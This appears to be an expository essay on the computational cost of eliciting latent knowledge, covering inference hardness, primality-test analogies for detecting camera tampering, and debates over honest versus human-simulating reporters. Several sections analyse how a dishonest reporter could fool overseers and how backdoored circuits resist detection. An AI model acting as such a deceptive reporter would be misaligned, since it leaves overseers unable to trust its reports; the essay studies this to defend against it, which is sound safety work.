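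A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Yet the encrypted text may contain all the information needed to identify the message. If the message is a page of English, almost certainly only one key turns the encrypted text into readable English, so the true message has a probability close to 1 under the world model's tables. With a *one-time pad*, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message, every message of the right length remains exactly as likely as it was before anyone saw the encrypted text, so a model can correctly answer, with little computation, that it can't tell which message was sent.

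The predictor does almost as well without decrypting the message. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the output of a good modern cipher from random bits. A predictor that gives each new bit a probability of 1/2 therefore does about as well as any efficient predictor could.

This changes if the message has visible consequences. Suppose the recipient, who has the key, will hold up the decrypted message to the camera at noon. A predictor that could break the cipher would forecast the video better, so training would favour breaking it, but no efficient algorithm can. The predictor has to guess the message until noon, when the video shows it and the question of what it says becomes easy.

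Christiano and colleagues bring up encryption when they discuss one person operating the vault while an identical person watches. The two have the same world model, but the operator already knows the message because they wrote it. A predictor can be in either position. It has the answer from the start if the planned actions it receives as input include the message, but it may never work out the answer if it receives only the picture.

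### Questions about the past

A question that the predictor never had to answer can also be easy. In a *hidden Markov model*, the world is in one of K hidden states at each moment. The next state depends only on the current one, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment. Let T(z, z′) be the probability of moving from state z to state z′, and E(z, x) the probability that state z produces observation x.

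Forecasting requires only a belief about the present state. *Filtering* computes this belief in a forward pass. Let αₜ(z) be the probability of seeing the first t observations and being in state z at time t. We start with α₁(z) = P(z) × E(z, x₁), and each new observation updates it:

αₜ(z′) = E(z′, xₜ) × Σ αₜ₋₁(z) × T(z, z′),

where the sum runs over z. Dividing αₜ by its total over all states gives the current belief, bₜ. The forecast for the next observation is then

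P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σ bₜ(z) × T(z, z′) × E(z′, xₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. Once the predictor has bₜ, it can discard everything that came before.

Finding the probability of a past state given everything seen since, which is called *smoothing*, takes a second pass that runs backwards. Let βₜ(z) be the probability of all the observations after time t, given state z at time t. At the last time, n, set βₙ(z) = 1, and then work back:

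βₜ(z) = Σ T(z, z′) × E(z′, xₜ₊₁) × βₜ₊₁(z′),

where the sum runs over z′. The probability of state z at time t, given all n observations, is αₜ(z) × βₜ(z) divided by the total of these products over all states.

Suppose a door in the vault is equally likely to start locked or unlocked. Each hour it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. A sensor gives the correct reading with probability 0.8. It reads "unlocked", then "locked", then "locked".

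| Hour | Reading | P(unlocked), readings so far | P(unlocked), all three readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlocked | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Locked | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Locked | 0.16 | 0.16 |

For the first hour, α₁ is 0.4 for "unlocked" and 0.1 for "locked", while β₁ is 0.106 and 0.538. The smoothed probability of "unlocked" is therefore 0.0424 / (0.0424 + 0.0538) ≈ 0.44. Given the later readings, it is more likely than not that the door was locked all along and the first reading was wrong.

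To forecast the fourth reading, the predictor uses only the 0.16 in the third row, which gives a probability of 0.34 that the sensor will read "unlocked". It does not revise the earlier 0.80, and a reporter could not find the corrected figure in the predictor's current belief. Suppose a hundred "locked" readings follow the first reading. The current belief is then almost the same whatever the first reading was, but the probability that the door was unlocked in the first hour is 37% if the first reading was "unlocked" and 4% if it was "locked". To compute that probability, the reporter needs the old readings or a record of the forward pass.

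Each of the two passes takes roughly K² multiplications per observation, where K is the number of states, so answering the question for every past hour takes about twice the work of a single pass. With 1,000 states and 10,000 observations, each pass takes about 10 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds. The two passes are a form of variable elimination, which is fast here because the graph of a hidden Markov model is a tree, with treewidth 1.

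If we know the question in advance, we can also build it into the forward pass. For example, we can add a small counter to the hidden state to find out whether the door was ever unlocked for three hours in a row. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes the general rule that if a model has a finite number of hidden states, and a machine with a finite number of states can check a condition, we can combine the two to compute exact answers.

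All this depends on K being small. If the hidden state consists of 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another, K is 2¹⁰⁰, and the forward pass is as infeasible as the backward one. A predictor for such a world would need a shortcut even to make forecasts.

### Missing text

Language models have no such short list of states. They are *autoregressive*, which means that they produce a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each token that may depend on everything before it. The probability of a whole text is the product

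P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor takes little computation, so scoring a complete text does too. Scoring takes far more when part of the text is missing. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love". For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the exact calculation sums over about 2 × 10⁸⁹ possible beginnings. Sampling avoids this sum only if the ending is common.

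Some models may have a structure that makes the sum easier, but Pachet and Roy prove that, under the usual assumptions, no general method is efficient. Their construction turns a logical formula into a text model. For the earlier formula, (x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), the model writes three random bits, one for each variable, and checks whether they satisfy it. If they do, the text ends; otherwise, the model adds one of two filler symbols at random and then ends the text.

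Every next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, because checking a given assignment is easy. But the probability that the text ends right after the bits is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, here 4/8, and computing that share exactly is #P-hard, as it was for the formula's Bayesian network. Even finding a most probable text is NP-hard. In the example, each text with a satisfying assignment has probability 1/8 and each other text has probability 1/16, so anyone who found a most probable text could tell whether the formula is satisfiable.

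Filling a gap in a text is hard for the same reason. A model can simply continue from a fixed beginning, but to account for a fixed ending it must sum over everything that could fill the gap. Pachet and Roy note that practical systems for filling gaps in text or music either approximate this sum or use a model trained separately for the task. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, a separate model cannot always be an exact replacement. Under that assumption, there are an efficient autoregressive model and an efficient yes-or-no test such that no efficient autoregressive model can produce all of the original model's texts that pass the test and no others.

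Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that the difficulty of computing a visible text's probability depends on whether the hidden part comes before or after it. If a model writes visible text and then hidden notes, the notes don't make the probability harder to compute, because we can stop multiplying where they begin. But if the notes come first, the model might use them to write down an assignment of values, then write a visible formula that the assignment satisfies. Each step is easy for the model, but a reader who sees only the formula would have to solve the satisfiability problem to decide whether the model could have written it at all. This is the same asymmetry as reasoning with and against the arrows of a Bayesian network.

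Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on what an efficient predictor can do. Consider texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, where each text has a weight that depends only on its length. Checking a complete text and computing its weight are easy, but predicting the first bit after the formula requires determining whether any satisfying assignment starts with 1. Lin and colleagues alter each formula so that it always has a satisfying assignment, but has one that starts with 1 only if the original formula was satisfiable. Predicting this bit therefore solves the original problem. Even approximating such next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

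Under the standard assumption that polynomial-sized circuits cannot solve NP-complete problems, no amount of training can make an autoregressive model fit these texts if its size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text. A model with exponentially many parameters could fit them by storing the answers.

So a predictor that uses little compute can forecast accurately while questions of this kind stay hard for it, but only if its forecasts don't depend on answering them. When a forecast does depend on one, as with the decrypted message at noon, the predictor gets it wrong or hedges.

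The proofs concern models built to contain hard formulas, and it is less clear what they imply for the language models people use. Pachet and Roy suggest that the hardness results fit these models' familiar failures to match a rhyme or syllable count. That is weak evidence, because a model can also miscount syllables for simpler reasons, and most lines of verse do not encode a hard logical formula. Still, exact answers do seem to be unavailable in practice. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) points out that the internal state of such a network depends on the entire history, so the forward and backward passes of a hidden Markov model don't apply. Beam search, a common method that keeps only the most promising continuations, finds some of the relevant texts, so it gives only a lower bound on the probability.

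### Primes and their impostors

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was exploring a way to detect tampering without asking the predictor any questions. Normally the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. When someone has tampered with the camera, it makes the same forecast because someone has designed a convincing fake. If these are two distinct mechanisms inside the predictor, a program might be able to tell which one produced a given forecast. Paul Christiano asked whether this is always possible in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* His best candidate for a case where this is hard came from testing whether numbers are prime.

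The *Fermat test* checks a number n by picking a random smaller number a, the base, and computing the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Repeated squaring makes the calculation fast even if n has thousands of digits. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail when the test is repeated with new bases. For example, 15 fails with base 2 because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

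A few composite numbers pass for every base. These are the *Carmichael numbers*, which *Ghostbusting Old Factoring Ideas* defines as products N of distinct primes p such that p − 1 always divides N − 1. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each prime gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

Fermat's little theorem states that if a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So if 3 does not divide a, then a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and so does a⁵⁶⁰, which is (a²)²⁸⁰. The same holds for 11 and 17, because a⁵⁶⁰ is also a power of a¹⁰ and of a¹⁶. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by each of these primes. If one of the primes divides a, both remainders for that prime are 0. Since 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, a⁵⁶¹ and a also leave the same remainder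 when divided by 561, so 561 passes for every base.

Carmichael numbers are rare. There are 78,498 primes below one million but only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who ran the test on random numbers could easily conclude that every number that passes is prime.

| Testing numbers | Predicting the camera |
|---|---|
| n passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond |
| n is prime | The diamond is there |
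| n is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the camera |
| A search for an n that passes and has some further property | A search for a plan that looks good on video |

Rare impostors matter because a search can select for them. Suppose we want a number between 100 and 1,000 that passes for every base and is also a multiple of 17. No prime qualifies, so the search returns 561. The extra condition obviously excludes primes here, but a less obvious one could exclude them without anyone noticing. Similarly, if tampering is easier than guarding the diamond, a search for plans that look good may mostly find tampering. The predictor would run the same calculation for both kinds of plan, with no step that distinguishes them. Christiano thinks one could reasonably say that such a predictor doesn't know whether the camera is showing the truth.

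### Better tests

The analogy is imperfect because good primality tests exist. The *Miller–Rabin test* examines the intermediate steps of almost the same calculation. If n is prime and y² leaves a remainder of 1, then n divides y² − 1 = (y − 1)(y + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so the remainder of y itself is 1 or n − 1. For 561 with base 2, we start at the exponent 560 and keep halving:

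| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 cannot be prime. In this case the test also gives factors, because 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and the greatest common divisors of 561 with 66 and 68 are 33 and 17.

In the Miller–Rabin test, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that an odd composite number is composite, so testing 20 random bases leaves a less than one in a trillion chance of mistaking it for a prime. Testing each base takes about as much computation as a Fermat test, so telling primes from Carmichael numbers is tractable.

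Christiano worries that a model might learn the Fermat test in training without learning a better one. Another strong test, a randomised form of the AKS test, replaces the base a with a + X, where X is an unknown, and checks whether (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ have the same remainders. Both stronger tests resemble the Fermat test, but there is no obvious automatic way to turn it into either of them. They are also somewhat more complicated, so learning one could be much harder than learning the Fermat test. People knew the Fermat test long before they found a robust test in the 1970s.

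Christiano hoped for a compact recipe that would make the Fermat test reliable, such as a list of which parts to randomise. If the recipe needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding the better test might take no more compute than finding the original. The total compute a reporter needs would depend on how much of the predictor's work it could reuse in this way.

### Facts that explain a forecast

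The primality example differs from encryption in what explains the predictor's success. With a good cipher, we can explain why the predictor forecasts as well as it does without mentioning what any message says. In the door example, the corrected belief about the first hour plays no part in the forecast for the fourth. But we have to mention primes to explain why 78,541 numbers below a million pass the Fermat test for every base. Whether n is prime affects the output, even though no step of the calculation contains the answer to "Is n prime?"

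Christiano gives another example, which uses a determinant to test whether every worker can be given a different job, an arrangement called a complete matching. A table of workers and jobs has a random number wherever a worker can do a job and zero everywhere else. Each complete matching contributes one product of these numbers to the table's determinant, with a plus or minus sign, so a nonzero determinant shows that a complete matching exists. The products could cancel to zero even when one exists, but this almost never happens if the numbers come from a large enough range. For 100 workers, computing the determinant takes a few hundred thousand multiplications, and none of the intermediate results need be a matching.

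We can still extract a matching with a reasonable amount of computation. We replace the entries with zeros one at a time, and restore an entry whenever removing it makes the determinant zero. The entries left at the end form a matching. For 100 workers this takes at most 10,000 further determinants, which is polynomial but thousands of times more work than the original calculation. The factors of a large number can be much harder to extract. When a number fails the Fermat test, we know that it has factors, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers can find them efficiently in general. A fact can therefore shape a model's output while remaining implicit, and making it explicit can take anywhere from almost no computation to more than any computer could supply.

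### The conjecture about mechanisms

ARC's preferred plan in 2022 depended on the conjecture that an efficient program can always distinguish sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this conjecture is true and is enough to rule out undetected tampering. The main evidence was that nobody at ARC had a counterexample, meaning a function that can give the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell them apart. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a circuit does but be impossible to detect.

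This evidence is limited. A claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and such sweeping claims are usually false. The determinant and the Fermat test weaken the intuition that a structure must be explicit to influence an output. Counterexamples are also hard to search for because no one has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Even if an efficient way to distinguish such mechanisms always exists, training might not find it.

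A later theorem gives another reason for doubt. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a circuit's output on one randomly chosen input while leaving almost all its other outputs the same. A defender receives a circuit and an input, and must decide whether the attacker changed the circuit's output on that input. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender succeeds for all polynomial-size circuits, although one does for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. The theorem does not refute the conjecture, because the attacker scrambles the circuit on purpose and knows which input is special. Training a predictor involves no such attacker, but it may not produce a record of how the predictor works either.

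ARC has since put most of its effort into the more basic problem of finding explanations of neural networks at all, because Christiano thinks this will probably be the main obstacle. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he still expects that explaining a regularity would help to define training objectives in terms of the regularity's cause, which is necessary for detecting tampering by its mechanism, but ARC has done little recent work on this.

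## Must an honest reporter cost more than the predictor?

The cost of a reporter can mean the time it takes to run, the length of its description, or the computation needed to find it. These can differ enormously. Suppose again that the camera films a page of text encrypted with a 128-bit key. At least three programs would recover the message:

| Program | Length | Running time | Work needed to get the program |
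|---|---|---|---|
| Try every key until the text reads as English | Short | About 10¹⁹ years | An afternoon of programming |
| Decrypt with the right key, which is written into the program | Short | Under a second | Infeasible without the key |
| Look up the message in a table of all possible encrypted pages | Too long to store | One lookup | Infeasible |

Researchers who argued in 2021 and 2022 about the resources ELK requires often said "complexity" without specifying which of these they meant. ARC's conditions for a competitive solution limit running time and training computation, including the computation used to find the reporter. They don't limit the reporter's length, although a longer reporter may take more training to find.

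### Penalising slow reporters

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the easy training cases, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the two compute them. They considered adding a penalty to the reporter's error during training. If the labels contain no mistakes, training should favour the reporter with the smaller penalty.

One version penalises the reporter's length. This might favour a direct translator, which only needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. But those definitions could be long if the predictor tracks atoms or fields, since even counting the people in a room may then require a complicated translation. The human simulator's model stays the same length however large the predictor becomes, so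 the direct translator could end up longer.

Another version penalises computation time. Even to answer one simple question, the human simulator has to do inference in the human's network, starting from the predicted video. The predictor has already done inference in its own network, and the direct translator may be able to reuse the result. This advantage can grow as computers get faster, because if people label the training cases using as much computation as they can, the human simulator has to reproduce whatever they conclude. The saving in length, by contrast, can never exceed the length of the human model.

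The counterexample combines a huge predictor with a human model in which inference is fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, where almost any answer might depend on many of them. Even if the direct translator does very little with each node, it could need more computation in total than inference in the human's network. For illustration, suppose the predictor does 1,000 operations per node, and the direct translator does one operation on each of a tenth of the nodes.

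| Computation | Operations | Share of the predictor's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, one forecast | 10¹⁶ | 100% |
| Direct translator, one answer | 10¹² | 0.01% |
| Human simulator, if inference is easy | 10¹¹ | 0.001% |
| Human simulator, if inference is hard | 10¹⁴ | 1% |

The penalty favours the human simulator when inference is easy and the direct translator when it is hard. In both cases the direct translator needs only 0.01% as much compute as the predictor, so it is easily competitive. The counterexample therefore shows that training may choose the wrong reporter, but it does not show that the right one takes a lot of compute to run.

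Christiano and colleagues think it implausible that exact inference in the human's network would be tractable, because the world contains problems as hard as decryption. But a human simulator may not have to solve those problems to score perfectly in training, because it only has to match the labels. The people who write the labels, the human simulator and the direct translator could all be unable to decrypt a message. For the penalty to work, the training set would need questions that are hard to answer by inference in the human's network, that people have still labelled correctly, and whose answers the predictor has already computed while making its forecast. There must also be no easier way to speed up the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever dataset could meet such conditions, but they were much more hopeful about this counterexample than about their earlier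 ones.

### Shortcuts for dishonest reporters

A reporter can also save time by reading the predictor's work before it is finished. Suppose the predictor works out events in the order they happen. A thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips in front of the camera. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video to learn whether a person would notice. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, as well as for its own.

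Another kind of dishonest reporter defeats this penalty. It answers "yes, the diamond is safe" as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* a person will believe it is. Any argument that the diamond will be safe also proves this weaker claim, so this reporter can stop at least as early as an honest one, and sometimes much earlier. For example, a thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond forever, then steal it only if nobody can find out. The dishonest reporter stops once the camera is rigged, because it is then clear what people will believe, even though the theft itself is still undecided.

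Comparing answers across many inputs might increase the computation such dishonesty requires. For example, people could compare two nearly identical plans, one with blatant tampering and one with hidden tampering, and become suspicious if the reporter mentions only the blatant kind. A human simulator might have to consider a vast number of other inputs to keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues worry that it could instead use a model only slightly better than the human's. If the human's network has N nodes, this intermediate model has 2N and the predictor has 10¹² × N, then a million runs of the intermediate model involve 500,000 times fewer nodes than the predictor has.

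One critic objected that the intermediate model would miss any tampering that only the predictor understands and would fail the checks in those cases. ARC replied that the most suspicious patterns probably come from the largest differences between the human's beliefs and the predictor's, which a slightly better model could mostly correct. This is a guess about where the errors lie, and it could be wrong for the kinds of sophisticated tampering that worry ARC.

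In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions to ELK and received 197 proposals. Several of the counterexamples in its *ELK prize results* assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same. A dishonest reporter can get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. This is simpler and faster than translating only if the human simulator was already much simpler and faster, so the counterexample gives no additional evidence about how complex or slow an honest reporter must be.

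Intractable inference can also hinder dishonest reporters. Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state until the compressed state could still be used to answer many questions but no longer revealed what the camera would show. In theory, the best compression would be a dishonest one that encodes the human simulator's beliefs about which world is actual. But the simplest way to compute this encoding is to list every possible world, which is infeasible. The Alignment Research Center did not know whether any feasible version existed, and thought the proposal did make dishonest reporting harder.

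### Complex compared with what?

The contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, lists features that make ELK seem particularly hard. One is that the predictor's concepts can differ arbitrarily much from the human's, so specifying the direct translation can be very complex. Complexity here refers to the length of the translator's description. In March 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski discussed what is probably the same item, but took it to mean that the correct translation could require arbitrarily much computation.

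Demski argued that this would make ELK intractable. No efficient method can handle cases where the correct translation takes unlimited computation, so anyone hoping for a worst-case solution has to either show that such cases are impossible or narrow the problem. Demski also noted that a proof that some efficient method works would usually already include a limit on the translation's computation. A search for the right translator normally has to test candidates by running them, so if the search finishes in a reasonable time, the translator it finds must also run in a reasonable time, at least on the training cases.

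This argument works if the reporter's compute budget is fixed. But a larger predictor comes with a larger budget, and Christiano replied that the translator could be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms without being arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. For example, if the translator always needs 0.1% as many operations as the predictor, it needs 10⁹ when the predictor does 10¹², and 10¹⁷ when the predictor does 10²⁰.

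Demski had meant complexity relative to the predictor all along, and asked why that should have a limit. Christiano's answer was tentative. If the predictor knows only those facts that it uses to lower its loss, there is "some hope" that

cost of reporter ≤ cost of the predictor's relevant computation + a term for the human's model,

where the relevant computation is the part that uses those facts.

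How plausible this is depends on which resource we measure. Pointing to one of 10¹³ variables takes only 44 bits, so a human concept that corresponds to a single variable adds almost nothing to the reporter's length. But if a yes-or-no concept depends arbitrarily on 30 of the predictor's yes-or-no variables, describing it takes 2³⁰ bits, about a billion. The bound could still hold if the predictor has to combine those variables in the same way to make its forecasts, because the reporter can then copy that step.

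Whether a bound on the reporter's running time is useful depends on what its term for the human's model includes. The term may be small if it covers only converting the predictor's conclusions into a fixed set of human concepts. But exact inference in the human's network could take longer than the predictor's whole computation, and a bound that allowed for it would be useless.

Demski then proposed a measure of knowledge, L-knowledge, that counts both a program's length and its running time. Counting only one would be misleading, because one can often be traded for the other, as with the decryption programs above.

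### Questions that take extra steps

A participant in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, objected that Christiano's bound covers only what the predictor represents explicitly. The objection uses a *question net*, a variant of a Bayesian network in which each node holds a question and a belief about its answer. The predictor's net has a node for every question that its internal state already answers, and the reporter adds nodes for all the other questions people could ask. For instance, the predictor might represent where the diamond is and where the vault's walls are, but not whether the diamond is inside the vault, so the reporter has to work that out. The extra work has no limit, because people can ask unlimited questions, some of them arbitrarily hard.

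In this example the extra work is tiny. If the vault is a box, the reporter compares each of the diamond's three coordinates with two walls, for six comparisons in total. The rule for these comparisons is part of the human concept "inside", so Christiano's term for the human's model already covers it. The reporter can also feasibly compute other answers that the predictor never does, such as the corrected belief about whether the vault's door was locked in the first hour.

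The objection is stronger if the camera films a document showing a 2,048-bit number and someone asks for the number's prime factors. The predictor can represent every digit, and the person knows what a prime is, but factoring a well-chosen number of this size is infeasible with published methods on ordinary computers. The time an answer takes is therefore not bounded by the predictor's computation or the length of the human's model.

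The same post shows how to find an upper limit on the program length and running time needed to answer any single answerable question. We break the question into sub-questions, and break those down further, until the predictor's state contains the answers. Then we write a program for each step and add up the lengths and running times. To find out whether the diamond left the vault during a particular hour, a reporter could look up its position for each of 3,600 seconds and make six comparisons for each, 21,600 in total. A better program might need far fewer. The limit can also be too high to be useful. If we break the factoring question into "Is the number divisible by 2?", "Is it divisible by 3?" and so on, the limit is about 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

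No limit of this kind covers all questions, because there is always a harder one. But the owner of the SmartVault may need honest answers to only a few, such as whether the diamond is in the vault and whether anyone has interfered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues also restrict their goal to what they call "narrow" elicitation. If someone has kidnapped a person and put a double in front of the camera, the reporter need not explain how. It could even say the resemblance arose by chance, as long as it does not say the double is the kidnapped person living a normal life.

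Ruling out the normal explanation can take far less computation than finding the true one. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. So the question that matters for safety may be tractable even when a full account of what happened is not.

### Finding the right reporter

Even a short, fast reporter may be infeasible to find, like the decryption program that contains the key. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that training methods that ignore the predictor's internal workings cannot reliably find an honest reporter in the worst case.

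In this argument, a training method amounts to a ranking of possible reporters and a set of labelled examples. It chooses the highest-ranked reporter that doesn't contradict the examples. Two predictors can make identical forecasts while representing the world differently, and a reporter that is honest when used with one may be dishonest when used with the other.

Suppose two predictors each have two memory cells. Predictor A uses cell 1 to store whether the diamond is in the vault, and cell 2 to store whether the camera will show it there. Predictor B uses them the other way round. In all the training examples, the camera shows the diamond exactly when it is there.

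| Reporter | With predictor A | With predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads cell 1 | Says whether the diamond is there | Says whether the camera will show it |
| Reads cell 2 | Says whether the camera will show it | Says whether the diamond is there |

The two reporters are equally short and fast, and both fit all the examples with either predictor. A method that selects a reporter only by its length, speed and answers has no basis for choosing different cells for A and B. If it chooses the same cell for both, the reporter will be dishonest for one of them.

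A reader of the SERI MATS post, which extends Gao's argument, replied that a reporter attached to the wrong predictor would normally produce nonsense rather than a human simulator's answers. That is probably true of most pairs of predictors, but one pair like A and B is enough for a worst-case argument. The argument also doesn't rule out methods that examine how the predictor uses its cells. If A computes cell 2 from cell 1 and the state of the camera, then cell 1 comes earlier in the computation. The penalty on all the computation behind a reporter's inputs would then favour a reporter that reads cell 1, although that penalty has the weakness described above.

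The length of the direct translator affects the search too. If it is a million bits long, there are about 2^1,000,000 shorter programs. Each yes-or-no label rules out about half of the remaining programs whose answers are unrelated to the truth, so somewhat more than a million labels would eliminate nearly all of them. But no number of labels would eliminate the human simulator, because it agrees with every label that people give.

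Finding the part of the predictor that represents a given fact may also take a lot of computation. Proofs show that some basic versions of the search for circuits in neural networks are intractable, and that even approximating the answers can be intractable. Like the hardness results for Bayesian networks, these proofs concern worst cases.

There is some room for a search that uses a lot of compute. ARC hoped that training a reporter might take about a tenth as much compute as training the predictor, in which case doubling the reporter's share would raise the total by only about 9%. Changing how the predictor learns, for instance by forcing it to use human concepts, could hurt its performance much more. But in the discussion after its report, ARC said it did not know how to solve ELK even with a very large amount of compute, and guessed that anyone who could would be most of the way to a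 full solution. The main obstacle at that time was therefore the lack of any method that reliably selects the honest reporter, rather than the compute needed to run one.

### Ideal inference and actual predictors

The hardness results show that an honest reporter needs more compute than the predictor only if we assume that the reporter has to do the ideal inference that the predictor avoided. That inference, computing the probability of a theft given the video, is NP-hard, while the predictor runs in a reasonable time.

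A predictor that runs in a reasonable time on a difficult network has to use approximations, and an honest reporter only has to translate their results. Suppose the tables imply a 40% chance of theft, but the predictor's approximation gives 10%. An honest reporter answers "10%", which may take a single lookup. That answer is wrong about the chance of theft, but it correctly reports what the predictor concluded.

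NP-hardness becomes relevant when the predictor makes its forecast without estimating the answer. The reporter then has to derive the answer from what the predictor has computed, and a theorem about the worst case over all networks does not establish how much computation that particular step requires. It may require as little as running a Miller–Rabin test after a Fermat test, or as much as breaking a cipher.

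## Can the cost of inference be paid once, during training?

A reporter that has to infer its answers could still run quickly if most of the computation happened beforehand. The predictor's world model stays the same after training, while the videos and questions change, so a long computation on the model alone might save more computation than it uses over many questions.

*Parameterized Compilability* (Arteche Echeverría, 2022) illustrates the idea with a street map. A program could search the whole map every time it needs to find out whether two places are connected, or it could search once, label each place with its connected region, and then compare two labels for each question. For harder problems, the preparation may take as long as we like, but we have to be able to store the result. Without the storage limit, we could list the answer to every possible question.

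### Compiling a network into a circuit

*Knowledge compilation* translates a model into a form that makes questions quick to answer. For a Bayesian network, this form can be an arithmetic circuit. Each value of each variable gets an *indicator*, a number that is 0 if our observations rule the value out and 1 otherwise. In the three-variable vault, let t and n be the indicators for a theft and no theft, k and g for a fake and a genuine feed, and d and e for a picture of a diamond and of an empty pedestal. Leaving out impossible worlds, the probability of the observations is

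0.95 × n × g × d + 0.05 × t × (0.5 × k × d + 0.5 × g × e).

If the camera shows a diamond, then e = 0 and the other indicators are 1, so the circuit gives 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. Setting n = 0 as well gives 0.025, the probability that the camera shows a diamond and there was a theft. Dividing 0.025 by 0.975 gives 2.6%, as before.

*A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2013) avoids evaluating the circuit again for each question by differentiating the formula. The derivative with respect to t is 0.05 × (0.5 × k × d + 0.5 × g × e), which is 0.025 for this picture, the same number as before. One backward pass through a circuit computes the derivatives for all the indicators, in time proportional to the circuit's size. If the network has 1,000 variables, that pass gives the probability of every value of every variable, given the video.

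Written out in full, the formula has a term for every possible world. A circuit can be exponentially smaller because it shares common factors (*Learning Arithmetic Circuits*, 2012). Low treewidth guarantees a small circuit, but some networks with high treewidth also have one, because many of their dependencies disappear in particular cases. For example, if the feed is fake, the picture doesn't depend on what is in the room. According to *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024), any circuit that computes this formula with s operations gives marginal probabilities in time proportional to s, whatever its structure. But the November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP established that the network of workers and jobs has no polynomial-size circuit, so preparation cannot produce one.

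### Which forms answer which questions

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen compiled forms for logical formulas. Each represents a formula as a circuit of ANDs and ORs whose inputs are variables or their negations, and the forms differ in the rules the circuit must obey.

The formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) shows why rules help. If each variable is a fair coin, each clause is true with probability 3/4. Multiplying these gives 9/16, but the formula is actually true with probability 1/2. The multiplication fails because both clauses contain x₂. We can fix this by considering the two values of x₂ separately:

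(x₂ and x₁) or (not x₂ and x₃).

Now the parts joined by each AND share no variables, so we can multiply their probabilities. The two alternatives joined by the OR can't both be true, so we can add their probabilities. This gives the correct probability, 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

| Compiled form | Rule | Questions it answers in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | The parts of each AND share no variables | Can the formula be true? Does a given clause follow from it? |
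| d-DNNF | Also, the alternatives of each OR exclude each other | Also, how many assignments satisfy it? Is it always true? |
| Ordered decision diagram | Also, the circuit tests variables one at a time, in one fixed order | Also, does one formula imply another? |
| List of solutions | The form writes out every satisfying assignment | All of the above |

Stricter rules can make the compiled form much larger. For example, suppose a formula has 100 variables in 50 pairs and requires at least one variable in each pair to be true. A d-DNNF circuit for this formula needs only a few hundred connections, while the list of solutions has 3⁵⁰ entries, about 7 × 10²³. A d-DNNF circuit can also become huge if the formula's parts share many variables. Splitting on 30 shared variables, as we did on x₂, creates about a billion cases.

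### Questions that resist preparation

Some NP-hard problems become easy after preparation and others almost certainly do not, according to *Preprocessing of intractable problems* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2002). One problem that becomes easy is deciding whether a list of simple facts, such as "x₁ is true and x₅ is false", follows from a formula. We can check in advance whether the formula forces each variable to be true or forces it to be false, which takes 2,000 checks for 1,000 variables. Each check may take exponential time, but we can then answer every question of this kind from a small table.

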